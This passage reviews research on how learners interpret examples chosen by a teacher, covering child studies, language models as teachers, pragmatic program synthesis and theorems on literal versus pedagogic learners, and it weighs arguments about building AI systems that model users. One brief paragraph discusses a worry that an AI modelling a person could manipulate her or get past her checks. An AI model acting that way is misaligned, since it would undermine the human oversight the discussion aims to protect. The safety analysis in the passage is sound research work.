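Infants also seem to be sensitive to the source of examples. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz studied this in 15-month-olds in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (2010). Davis and Marcus (2014) summarise the design in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*. An experimenter took three blue balls from a box, showed that each one squeaked, and handed the infant a yellow ball that did not. When three quarters of the balls in the box were blue, 80% of infants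 squeezed the yellow ball, compared with only 33% when three quarters were yellow.

The infants saw the same three blue balls squeak whether the box was mostly blue or mostly yellow. Someone drawing at random from a large box would get three blue balls about 42% of the time if it was mostly blue, but less than 2% of the time if it was mostly yellow. Three blue balls from the mostly yellow box therefore suggest that the experimenter was picking them out, perhaps because only blue ones squeak.

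Neither experiment shows that learners think about a teacher's wish to help, because the difference between weak and strong sampling is enough to explain the results. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* notes that some researchers compare strong with weak sampling while others compare helpful with random sampling, and that the two comparisons lead to different inferences only in some contexts.

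### Inferences that depend on a helpful teacher

In one experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 28 people saw 27 lines of varying length, called "widgets", and chose three to teach someone else what widgets look like. Random choices would mostly have been lines of medium length, but nearly half the participants chose one short, one medium and one long line.

Another 84 people saw three widgets and then judged whether other lines were widgets. Some saw sets that a teacher had chosen and others saw random sets. Independently of this, the experimenters told half of them that a teacher had chosen the set and the other half that it was random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the set accepted a narrower range of lengths. What people were told had an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, regardless of which kind of set they saw. Strong sampling cannot explain this, since all the examples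 were real widgets under either description. But a teacher would have shown the extremes, so a line much longer than the examples is probably not a widget.

Another experiment used devices with three parts. In one, part A turns on both B and C. In another, A turns on B, which turns on C. Switching on A usually turns on everything in either device, but a teacher who wanted to explain the chain would also switch on B, to show that it turns on C without A. So students who believed that a teacher had switched on A twice favoured the device in which A controls both parts, while those who believed that someone was just trying to work out the device showed no significant preference.

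The students were worse at interpreting surprising results, such as a part that failed to come on. Only those who had first taught the devices to someone else drew the inferences the model predicts. Learners may need some experience of teaching to work out what a teacher had in mind.

Learning from a teacher also has a drawback. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. In most conditions, an adult first made it squeak. The researchers then counted how many of the other three functions each child discovered while playing alone.

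| What the child saw first | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (85 children)** | |
| An adult taught the child how the toy squeaks | 0.72 |
| The same, but the adult broke off to do something else | 1.30 |
| An adult made it squeak, apparently by accident | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 1.15 |
| **Second experiment (64 children)** | |
| An adult taught the child how the toy squeaks | 0.50 |
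| An adult taught another child nearby | 0.75 |
| An adult taught the child's parent nearby | 1.31 |
| An adult made it squeak for her own enjoyment | 1.00 |

Teaching reduced the number of discoveries by about half a standard deviation in the first experiment. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference by the children. A helpful teacher who knew of four functions would have shown all four, so a teacher who shows one and stops gives the child evidence that there are no others. If she breaks off early or discovers the squeak by accident, the child has no such evidence.

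The results for overheard lessons fit this explanation quite well. A child can learn about as much from a lesson meant for another child as from one meant for them, because the two children know similar things. A lesson for a parent might leave out what adults already know. The children learned to make the toy squeak equally well in both cases, which counts against the possibility that they paid less attention when the lesson was for a parent.

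The children's inference was false, since the experimenter knew about the other functions and deliberately didn't show them. Adults may be deceived in the same way. *Under the Influence (2026)* cites a finding by Fang and colleagues that listeners do not guard against speakers who exploit this sort of reasoning.

### How well people teach

Learners can rely on a teacher's choices only if teachers choose well. In a game that Shafto and colleagues devised, students saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help someone else find it. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside it were close to its edge. Six-year-olds also chose well in an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, which Shafto and colleagues cite. When the children had to teach a fact about dogs, they preferred to show a golden retriever, a dalmatian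 and a collie rather than three dalmatians.

When people teach thresholds, they depart from the theoretically optimal choice of examples. Suppose a user wants to flag every invoice above £500, with all amounts in whole pounds. A literal learner needs only two examples, "£500: no" and "£501: yes". Khan, Zhu and Mutlu used thresholds in a 2011 study of human teaching. In an older experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people teaching categories such as "small semicircles" tended to choose examples far from the boundary. Shafto and colleagues found a similar preference in their model when they assumed that the learner judges sizes imprecisely. Clear cases are safer because a person might mistake a semicircle just below the limit for one just above it.

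Examples far from a rule's cutoff suit human learners but can be less useful to a synthesizer, which treats a figure such as £501 as exact. If the user marks £100 as "no" and £2,000 as "yes", 1,900 whole-pound thresholds still fit.

Ho and colleagues compared people showing how to do a task with people just doing it. Each of 59 participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for helping a partner work out where it was. Two of the goals could be reached either by a route that also led towards another goal or by one that made the destination clear. People who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the study's model did not predict.

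In another task, people crossed a grid where stepping on some coloured tiles lost them points and other colours were safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it to a learner made detours over the safe colours, and some went back and forth between them. These demonstrations also helped a standard algorithm infer the demonstrator's goals, even though it assumes that the person is just doing the task. A learner can therefore benefit from a teacher's demonstrations without knowing that they are meant to teach.

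*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) is the study closest to programming by example. In it, 39 people, most with no programming experience, were asked to teach four rules about strings, such as "exactly five digits" or "starts and ends with square brackets", by giving any number of strings that did or did not fit. They gave between one and 13 examples per rule and mislabelled 6.6% of the examples.

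The teachers often gave a string that fit the rule, then a slightly changed version that didn't, such as "12345" followed by "1234A". Such pairs show where a rule stops applying. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by no more than two edits, they found 3.27 groups per set of examples, compared with about five when strings were shuffled at random between sets.

Some of the sets were still ambiguous. One teacher gave "[dog]", "[cat]" and "[123]" as strings that fit the bracket rule, and "dog", "cat" and "123" as strings that didn't. All six examples were also consistent with the rule "starts with a bracket", because the teacher never showed a string with only one bracket. Another teacher did include such strings. Human learners sometimes read too much into the examples. For example, some thought the five digits had to be in increasing order.

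Ouyang and Frank then built two learners. The literal learner favors short rules that fit the labels. The pragmatic learner assumes the examples come from a teacher who wants the literal learner to find the right rule and prefers to give few, short examples. For each candidate rule, it estimates how likely this teacher would be to give those examples. In one setting, the pragmatic learner assigned the right rule a probability of 80%, compared with 25% for the literal learner, but in the worst settings the two performed about equally well.

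These results are encouraging for pragmatic reading, but the test was fairly easy. The learners chose among only three rules at a time, and the imagined teacher could choose only from sets that real people had written for those same rules. Ouyang and Frank also warn that mislabelled examples could especially harm a learner that expects its teacher to be helpful.

### Language models as teachers

Recent studies have tested whether language models take the learner into account when they teach. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a student moves down through a network of circles and collects the points in each circle they reach. The student doesn't know all the links between circles. The teacher sees the whole network and the student's route, and can reveal one link.

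In one example, the student scores 4 points in total. At one circle, the student moves to a circle worth 1 point, although another link leads to one worth 3. The student presumably doesn't know about that link, and revealing it would raise the score to 6. A lazier teacher could ignore the student's route and always reveal a link between valuable circles.

Harootonian and colleagues tested 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Most of the models' teaching most closely resembled that of an ideal teacher who infers from the route which links the student is missing. People were more divided, with some teaching this way and others using rules of thumb. Human teachers taught better when the researchers first asked them to mark three links that the student probably didn't know. The language models marked sensible links too, but this did not reliably improve their teaching.

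Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could match the ideal teacher through learned shortcuts, without representing what the student knows. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. If a language model does infer what a student knows and how the student will act on new information, it has part of a general model of how people think and act, which is considerably more than it needs to interpret a few examples.

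There is less evidence on whether language models respond differently to deliberate teaching. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, changed its confidence in a translation less after deliberate feedback than after accidentally seeing someone else's attempt. This suggests that it discounted advice, whereas people tend to draw stronger conclusions from examples chosen by a teacher.

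### What the choice adds to programming by example

In these experiments, people inferred some of what a teacher meant from the teacher's choice of examples. This counts against a strong version of the argument's third premise, on which the choice contains no useful information for a learner. But the actual premise is only that the learner need not use this information, so we still need to know how much worse a synthesizer would do without it and what the synthesizer would need in order to use it.

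For some tasks, a synthesizer could use part of the information without modeling the teacher. With the product codes, for example, it could apply the size principle, which requires only an assumption about how the examples were sampled.

The size principle doesn't help with a task such as reformatting names, because every candidate program produces an output for every row. If the user picked rows at random, each row would be equally likely whichever program she wanted, so her choice of rows is informative only if she had a reason for it. To use that information, the synthesizer needs a model of how she chooses examples, and the equations of Shafto and colleagues are one way to specify this model. The model must include an estimate of what she thinks the synthesizer will infer, and it can mislead the synthesizer if she was interrupted or chose rows without much thought.

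A synthesizer that interprets examples literally avoids this risk, but people may teach it as if it were a person. Someone who has typed "[dog]: yes" and "dog: no" may think she has made the rule about brackets clear, and a human learner might well understand her. The synthesizer still needs an example with only one bracket, and she may not realise this until she sees a wrong output.

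## Synthesizers that ask why the user chose these examples

Some synthesizers try to work out, as a human learner would, what the person giving the examples had in mind. They mostly use the rational speech acts method, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012 as a model of conversation. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) illustrates the method with three cartoon faces. One is plain, one has glasses, and one has glasses and a hat. If a speaker can use only one word and says "glasses", the method predicts that a listener will choose the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the face with the hat would have said "hat".

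In programming by example, the user is the speaker, the synthesizer is the listener, and examples take the place of words.

### The method on a table of four programs

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, apply the method to four regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that match some strings and not others:

- `0{1}` matches exactly one 0.
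- `0+1{1}` matches one or more 0s followed by exactly one 1.
- `0{2}1+` matches exactly two 0s followed by one or more 1s.
- `0+1*` matches one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s, including none.

The user can give one of four strings as an example. The table shows how a literal listener divides its confidence among the regexes that match each string.

| Example | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
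|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 001 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column total | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 7/3 |

Suppose the user gives the string 01. The calculation has three steps:

1. The literal listener rules out the regexes that don't match and treats the rest as equally likely. Two regexes match 01, so `0+1{1}` and `0+1*` get 0.5 each.
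2. The informative speaker knows which regex she wants, and chooses each string in proportion to the literal listener's confidence in that regex. Dividing each cell by its column total gives her probabilities. If she wants `0+1{1}`, she gives 01 with probability (1/2) ÷ (5/6) = 0.60. If she wants `0+1*`, the probability is (1/2) ÷ (7/3) ≈ 0.21.
3. The pragmatic listener compares these two probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, 0.81, gives 0.74 for `0+1{1}` and 0.26 for `0+1*`.

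A user who wanted `0+1*` could have given a better example, 00, which matches no other candidate. The speaker in this calculation is the teacher from the psychologists' equations with α set to 1, a setting Ho and colleagues call probability matching.

The size principle alone explains much of the shift from 0.5 to 0.74, whether or not she is being helpful. `0+1{1}` matches two of the four strings and `0+1*` matches all four, so the principle gives them probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2024) cite a 2016 study by Franke and Degen, in which a model that assumed a speaker who chooses at random among true statements described most participants better than one that assumed a helpful speaker.

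The size principle doesn't help with reformatting names, but the three steps still can. Suppose a user wants to extract the surnames from a column of three names, and there are three candidate programs.

| Program | "Bill Gates" | "Kathleen S. Fisher" | "Oege de Moor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Gates | Fisher | Moor |
| Everything after the first space | Gates | S. Fisher | de Moor |
| Everything except the first name and initials | Gates | Fisher | de Moor |

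She types "Gates" in the first row, which fits all three programs. If she wanted the last word, she could have ruled out the other two programs by typing "Moor", and if she wanted everything after the first space, she could have done so by typing "S. Fisher". No single row identifies the third program, which gets all three surnames right. The same three steps therefore raise its probability from 33% to 41%, and the other two fall to just under 30% each.

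### Tests with people

Pu and other researchers introduced this approach to program synthesis in 2020, using programs that draw patterns of pebbles and coloured chickens and pigs on a grid. There were 17,976 programs and 343 possible examples. Participants saw a target pattern and revealed one square at a time until the synthesizer guessed the pattern or they gave up. On average, the 48 participants needed to reveal 2.8 fewer squares with a pragmatic synthesizer than with a literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic one easier.

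With the literal synthesizer, people did worse than the model speaker, a computer that chose its examples by the second step above. People may have been teaching the synthesizer as they would teach a person.

Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the method on 350 regexes for strings of 0s and 1s. Each of 30 participants, most of them graduate students, tried to communicate four regexes to both a pragmatic and a literal synthesizer, without knowing which was which. Half the participants could give only strings that the regex should match. They succeeded on 57 of 60 tasks with the pragmatic synthesizer and 29 of 60 with the literal one. The other half could also give strings that the regex should not match, and their success rates with the two synthesizers were nearly equal, at 98% and 97%.

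The pragmatic synthesizer still saved effort. Across both groups, participants gave it a median of two examples per task, compared with five for the literal one, and 87% preferred it. Several participants found non-matching strings harder to think of. Five blamed themselves when the literal synthesizer failed, and one wondered aloud whether they were adding bad examples. All five successfully communicated the same regex to the pragmatic synthesizer, either before or after that failure.

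However, the literal synthesizer was a weak baseline. It chose at random among the regexes that fit the examples, because preferring the shortest would always have produced `[01]*`, which matches every string. Real synthesizers such as FlashFill rank the programs that fit. A synthesizer that preferred regexes with fewer matches would also have avoided `[01]*`, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modelling the user as helpful.

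### PRAX and self-generated examples

The exact calculation is slow because it compares every pair of programs on every possible example, so the work grows in proportion to the number of examples times the square of the number of programs. For the grid patterns, it takes about 110 billion steps without shortcuts. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* reduces the work by treating the parts of a program as independent.

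Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, use the calculation only during training. Their method, PRAX, has two neural networks. One writes examples for a regex, and the other writes a regex from examples. Both start by training on randomly chosen examples, and then each round goes as follows:

1. Pick a regex. The first network proposes examples for it, and the second proposes other regexes that fit the examples chosen so far.
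2. Put these in a small table and choose the example that an informative speaker would be most likely to give.
3. Repeat until there is a full set of examples, then train both networks on many such sets.

After five rounds, the second network works as the synthesizer. It generates up to 500 regexes, discards those that don't fit the user's examples, and returns the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In one case, a user gave a 4 followed by a long row of As. A network trained on random examples returned "a 4 and at least one A", while PRAX correctly returned "at least two". A user who wanted to allow a single A would probably have shown "4A".

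Eleven people tried to communicate regexes to three synthesizers, using up to ten examples for each regex. PRAX identified 66.1% of the regexes, and the network trained on random examples identified 43.4%. A third network, trained further on examples that people wrote for 400 regexes, identified 58.7%. The difference between PRAX and the third network is small compared with the margin of error, so self-generated examples seem to have been about as good as human ones.

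Vaduguru and colleagues say PRAX uses no human-provided data in training, but people still influenced the result. The researchers used human examples for 40 regexes to decide which round's network to keep. The regexes came from templates based on questions from programming forums, and both networks started from ByT5, a language model pretrained on human text. The experiment therefore shows only that a synthesizer can be trained without people's examples, which is narrower than showing it can be built without human influence.

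### Distilling the reasoning into one order

Pu and colleagues found a more radical shortcut by proving that, when the user gives only one example, a fixed ranking of the programs reproduces every choice the pragmatic listener would make.

The table of four regexes shows why. Dividing 1 by each column total gives every regex a score:

| Regex | Score |
|---|---|
| `0{2}1+` | 3 |
| `0{1}` | 2 |
| `0+1{1}` | 1.2 |
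| `0+1*` | 0.43 |

For the string 01, only the last two regexes fit. Their scores of 1.2 and 0.43 are in the same ratio as the pragmatic listener's 0.74 and 0.26, so the scores give the same answer without any reasoning about a speaker. This is also true for the other three strings.

The proof generalises this. The first step multiplies each row of the table by some number, the second multiplies each column, and the third multiplies each row again. When the user gives a string, all the regexes that match it are in the same row, so the row numbers affect them equally and only the column numbers can rank one above another. Further rounds only multiply the rows and columns by more numbers, so an order exists however many rounds there are. So with one example, a pragmatic listener is the same as a literal listener with a particular prior.

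Regexes that are easy to single out with an example rank lower. `0+1*` comes last because it matches every string, including one that no other regex matches. `0{2}1+` comes first because it matches only 001, which two other regexes also match, so a user who wants it has no better example to give.

With several examples, an order can only approximate the full calculation. Pu and colleagues had a model speaker communicate every program to the pragmatic listener, and recorded how the listener ranked the remaining programs after each example. They then combined these rankings into one order, either by repeatedly swapping pairs of programs that were in the wrong order or by training small neural networks to score programs.

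They tested an order made by swapping with eight people on a set of 3,500 regexes, which is too large for the exact calculation to respond to a user quickly enough. Participants communicated 93.75% of their regexes successfully, compared with 65.63% with a literal synthesizer. The group was small and came from the researchers' own institution.

They also replayed the examples people gave in the 2020 and 2023 studies. The table shows how often each synthesizer found the target.

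| Examples that people gave to | Literal | Order by swapping | Order by networks | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal synthesizer, grid patterns | 63.8% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Pragmatic synthesizer, grid patterns | 15.5% | 49.8% | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| Literal synthesizer, regexes | 28.3% | 81.7% | 35.0% | 88.3% |
| Pragmatic synthesizer, regexes | 13.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 81.7% |

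The better order came fairly close to the exact calculation in most cases and ran more than 100 times faster. The networks gave the better order for grid patterns, but swapping gave a far better one for regexes, so a designer without such recordings might have chosen the wrong method. The replays also put the literal synthesizer at a disadvantage in the second and fourth rows, because those users stopped once the pragmatic synthesizer had guessed correctly, so the recordings lacked the further examples a literal one needed.

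### Why several examples can defeat any order

The exact calculation can depend on more than a fixed order. Suppose, for example, that a user can mark only rows she wants flagged, and the language has four programs.

| Program | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flag | flag | flag | – |
| B | flag | flag | – | flag |
| C | flag | – | – | flag |
| D | – | flag | flag | – |

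After she marks row 1, the candidates are A, B and C. She then marks row 2, which rules out C. If she had wanted A, she could have identified it by marking row 3, which B and C don't flag. No row would have identified B, because A also flags row 2 and C also flags row 4. Since she didn't mark row 3, the pragmatic listener gives B a probability of 58%.

If she marks the same rows in the opposite order, the candidates after row 2 are A, B and D. Marking row 4 would have left only B, while no row would have left only A. The pragmatic listener therefore gives A a probability of 58%.

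A fixed order has to put either A or B higher, so it cannot match both answers. Pu and colleagues call such conflicts cycles, and some involve three or more programs. The proof for one example doesn't extend to two because the column totals for the second example depend on which programs the first one eliminated. The more cycles there are, the more answers a fixed order fails to match, and Pu and colleagues leave open how to predict the number of cycles from the table.

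### Whether a fixed order is a model of the teacher

The distilled order is a difficult case for the third premise of the argument from examples, that the learner need not use the fact that a person chose the examples. At run time, the synthesizer eliminates the programs that don't fit and returns the highest-ranked one left, just as a literal synthesizer with a ranking would, but the order exists only because someone simulated a helpful teacher.

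The order is arguably still a model of the teacher. For a single example, it gives exactly the answers that explicit reasoning about the teacher would give. It also relies on the same assumption that the user's examples are helpful, and it makes the same mistakes when they aren't. Similarly, a chess endgame table lists the best move for each position without describing an opponent, but those moves are best only on the assumption that the opponent replies well. Pu and colleagues suggest that people may interpret each other using such an order, distilled over time from slower reasoning. If so, saying that the order doesn't model a speaker might imply that many human listeners don't either.

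However, the list alone can't be used to predict anything about the user, such as which row she will show next. A synthesizer with an explicit model of the user could lower its estimate of her helpfulness after some careless examples, but one with only a fixed order couldn't. Someone inspecting the list also couldn't tell that it came from a simulated teacher. Pu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Muggleton that ranks programs by length and specificity, so a designer could arrive at a similar order just by preferring short, specific programs.

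For Kumar and Garrabrant's purposes, it seems better not to count the order as a model of the teacher. A system can't manipulate a person or get past her checks without some way to predict what she will do or notice, and a list of programs doesn't provide one. But their worry about mistakes still applies, because a false assumption about the teacher can do as much damage in a list as in an explicit model and is harder to find there.

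Pu and colleagues computed their orders without human data, using only a table of programs and examples and the assumption that the speaker is helpful. The order isn't quite a human-shaped prior either, because it doesn't reflect what people want. `0{2}1+` comes first in the small table because it is hard to single out, not because users often need it. This partly supports the second premise, which requires a program space not derived from people. A synthesizer can get part of a useful ranking from the program space itself, and the same calculation would work if the teacher were another machine.

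But the listener's answer depends on which strings the designer includes in the table. If we add the string 0011, which matches `0{2}1+` and `0+1*`, the score of `0{2}1+` falls from 3 to 1.2, level with `0+1{1}`. Given the string 001, the pragmatic listener used to assign 65% to `0{2}1+` and 26% to `0+1{1}`, and now it assigns 44% to each. The list of examples the user could have given therefore acts as a hidden part of the prior. A designer working with strings of 0s and 1s can include every string up to some length, but for a column of names, the designer would need to know which rows a user might have chosen.

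### Language models as speakers and listeners

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in ordinary language. The other things a speaker might have said depend on common sense, social conventions and other knowledge of the world, so most models have worked only for restricted sets of examples that researchers specified in advance.

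A language model can supply these alternatives. *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose among Python programs when the user gives a written instruction instead of examples. The model writes ten candidate programs and, for each one, an instruction a user might have given to ask for it. The method then compares the candidates in pairs. For each program in a pair, it measures how much better the user's instruction suits that program than the other program's instruction does. The program with the larger difference wins. A candidate's final score combines the share of comparisons it wins with how well it fits all the instructions.

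This method had the highest average accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of language model and test set. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to apply pragmatic reasoning to spreadsheet formulas gave negative results. Their method also relies on human knowledge, which the order of regexes did not, because its alternative instructions come from a model trained on what people write. *PragReST* (2026) describes a language model that improves its own pragmatic reasoning by generating and checking its training cases without human labels, although the model it starts from has already learned from human text.

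Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a language model as a prior over Python programs, without adding a model of the teacher. Each example only rules out the programs that don't fit it. After the first few examples, the synthesizer chooses the inputs and the user supplies the outputs, so the user no longer makes a choice of examples for the synthesizer to interpret.

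## Whether it is safer to read examples literally

A synthesizer usually can't tell whether a user chose her examples carefully or typed the first rows she saw. It may therefore read them pragmatically when she wasn't trying to teach, or literally when she was. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. They studied robots that infer what a person wants from watching them act, but they proved their main result for any task in which the person and machine share a payoff.

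### Grass and pavement

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person cross a park by one of two equally good routes, one over grass and one on pavement. If grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to get across is equally likely to take either route. A person who is teaching the robot always walks on the grass in that case, because doing so shows the robot that grass is allowed.

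Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether grass is fine and sees someone take the pavement. A literal learner assumes she only wants to get across, so it gives "grass is fine" a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1), or 1/3. A pragmatic learner assumes she is teaching and gives it a probability of zero. The literal learner is less certain than it could be if she was teaching, but if she wasn't, the pragmatic learner has ruled out something that has a one in three chance of being true.

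The difference affects the robot's decisions if most parks allow walking on the grass. With a prior of 80% for "grass is fine", a walk on the pavement lowers the literal learner's confidence only to 2/3, so it still guesses that grass is fine, while the pragmatic learner switches to "off limits". The table shows how often each learner guesses correctly.

| | Person is teaching | Person is just crossing |
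|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic learner | 100% | 60% |
| Literal learner | 80% | 80% |

### The theorem

Let H₀ be a person who is just acting and R₀ the learner that responds best to her. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the learner that responds best to H₁. U(H, R) is the payoff that person and learner share, such as the probability that the learner infers the right goal. Milli and Dragan prove that

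U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each step takes one line:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because that is what it means here to teach R₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.

A literal learner with a person who is teaching therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a person who is just acting. In the park, the four values are 100%, 80%, 80% and 60%.

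The theorem allows a teacher to be irrational in any way, as long as her teaching doesn't leave a literal learner worse off. It assumes much more about the learners, since each must respond in the best possible way to the kind of person it expects, which requires an accurate model of that person.

Designers can choose the learner, but they can't control how people give examples. The theorem guarantees only how well the learner does in the worst case. In the park, the literal learner is right at least 80% of the time and the pragmatic one at least 60%. But if more than half of the people are teaching, the pragmatic learner is right more often on average, so the choice depends on how many people actually teach.

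### A test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested this with data from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, which had 60 participants. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. The learners inferred the most probable of the eight from a person's route. The literal learner assumed that people tend to take the steps that earn them the most. The pragmatic learner assumed that they also try to raise a literal learner's confidence in the correct reward function.

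The pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal learner when people were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that expecting to be taught did not help the pragmatic learner. It did better than the literal learner with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so the problem was how real people differed from the model.

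This is partly because some of the people who were meant to teach didn't behave like teachers. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pragmatic learner would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

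A better model of the teachers didn't solve the problem. Milli and Dragan tried one in which a person chooses each step by the teaching model half the time and by the literal model otherwise. It predicted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone, but using it did not make the pragmatic learner more accurate.

### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. We can think of it as nine users who each want program A or program B and show the synthesizer one of three rows. The table gives the number of users who showed each row and the probabilities that two models assign to those choices.

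| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three users who want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six users who want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, for A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Accurate model, for B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Skewed model, for B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the users' choices exactly, and it gives the nine choices together four times the probability that the skewed model does. To infer what a user wants, suppose the synthesizer treats A and B as equally likely beforehand. Rows 1 and 3 identify the program under either model. For row 2, the accurate model gives each program 1/2, while the skewed model gives B 2/3. Two of the three users who showed row 2 wanted B, so the skewed model assigns a higher probability to the right answers, (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 against (1/2)³ = 1/8. (The paper prints the exponent 2 as a 3, which would reverse the result.)

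The skewed model does better here only because its error offsets a bad prior, which doesn't reflect that twice as many users wanted B as A. With the right prior, the accurate model would also reach 4/27 and the skewed one would fall to about 0.128. But the general point holds even with the right prior, because an inference depends on how much likelier a choice is under one goal than under another. A model can therefore be badly wrong about which of several telltale rows people prefer without harming the inference, while a small error about an ambiguous row can lead to the wrong program.

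Later research on inferring goals from behaviour is somewhat more encouraging about using better models of people. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a tiny error in a model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. But under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

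### The case for expecting to be taught

Dragan had also worked on two of the main papers for the opposite view. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. They prove that the person's best strategy isn't always to act as an expert would alone.

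In their example, the person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach.

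This is a good reason for people to teach, but a weaker reason for robots to interpret their examples pragmatically. The robot that makes 50 of each in response to her choice is a literal learner, which assumes that she is acting as an expert. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, a literal learner also did better with instructive demonstrations than with expert ones. These results support the second step of Milli and Dragan's chain and are compatible with building literal robots.

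Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argue for pragmatic robots in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. When she waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, but a literal one doesn't. With four recipes, a pragmatic robot and a person trying to teach it cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a person who ignored what the robot might infer. The researchers didn't test a pragmatic robot with a person who waits for no particular reason.

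In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the newest defence of pragmatic reading, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) address the worry about wrong models. They prove that a literal robot's confidence can have a limit that no single action by the person can raise. The park with the 80% prior is an example. If grass is off limits, the most a person can do is take the pavement, and the literal learner will still think grass is probably fine. In the paper's own example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. If the literal robot starts more than 2/3 confident in the wrong shape, the pair will end up building it whatever the person does, whereas a pragmatic robot changes course after one block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are easier to correct even when their model of the person is inaccurate.

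A robot that responds more strongly to a person's actions also responds to actions she didn't mean as signals. When someone who is just crossing the park takes the pavement, the pragmatic learner concludes that grass is off limits, and it is wrong two times out of three. The literal learner can still revise its conclusion with more evidence. After three walks on the pavement, its confidence that grass is fine falls to 1/3. It needs three examples where the pragmatic learner needs one, which is acceptable in a park but too many if the blocks run out first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their view with proofs and simulations, so we don't yet know whether real people would teach well enough for the pragmatic robot to do better.

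### From demonstrations to input-output examples

The theorem's guarantee doesn't always cover the kind of literal reading that synthesizers use. Its literal learner responds optimally to a person who isn't teaching, which can require more than ruling out inconsistent programs. For example, a user might want one of the four regexes in the previous section's table and choose at random among the strings that match it. A synthesizer that chooses at random among the consistent regexes will find hers 46% of the time. The pragmatic listener will find it 69% of the time, even though she isn't teaching. The size principle also gives 69%, because it is the best response to this user. When users can give only matching strings, a literal synthesizer therefore needs the size principle or something like it for the guarantee to apply.

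Vaithilingam and colleagues' participants reached this kind of limit. With the literal synthesizer and only matching strings as examples, they failed on 23.3% of tasks after using every possible example, because no matching string can rule out a regex that matches even more strings.

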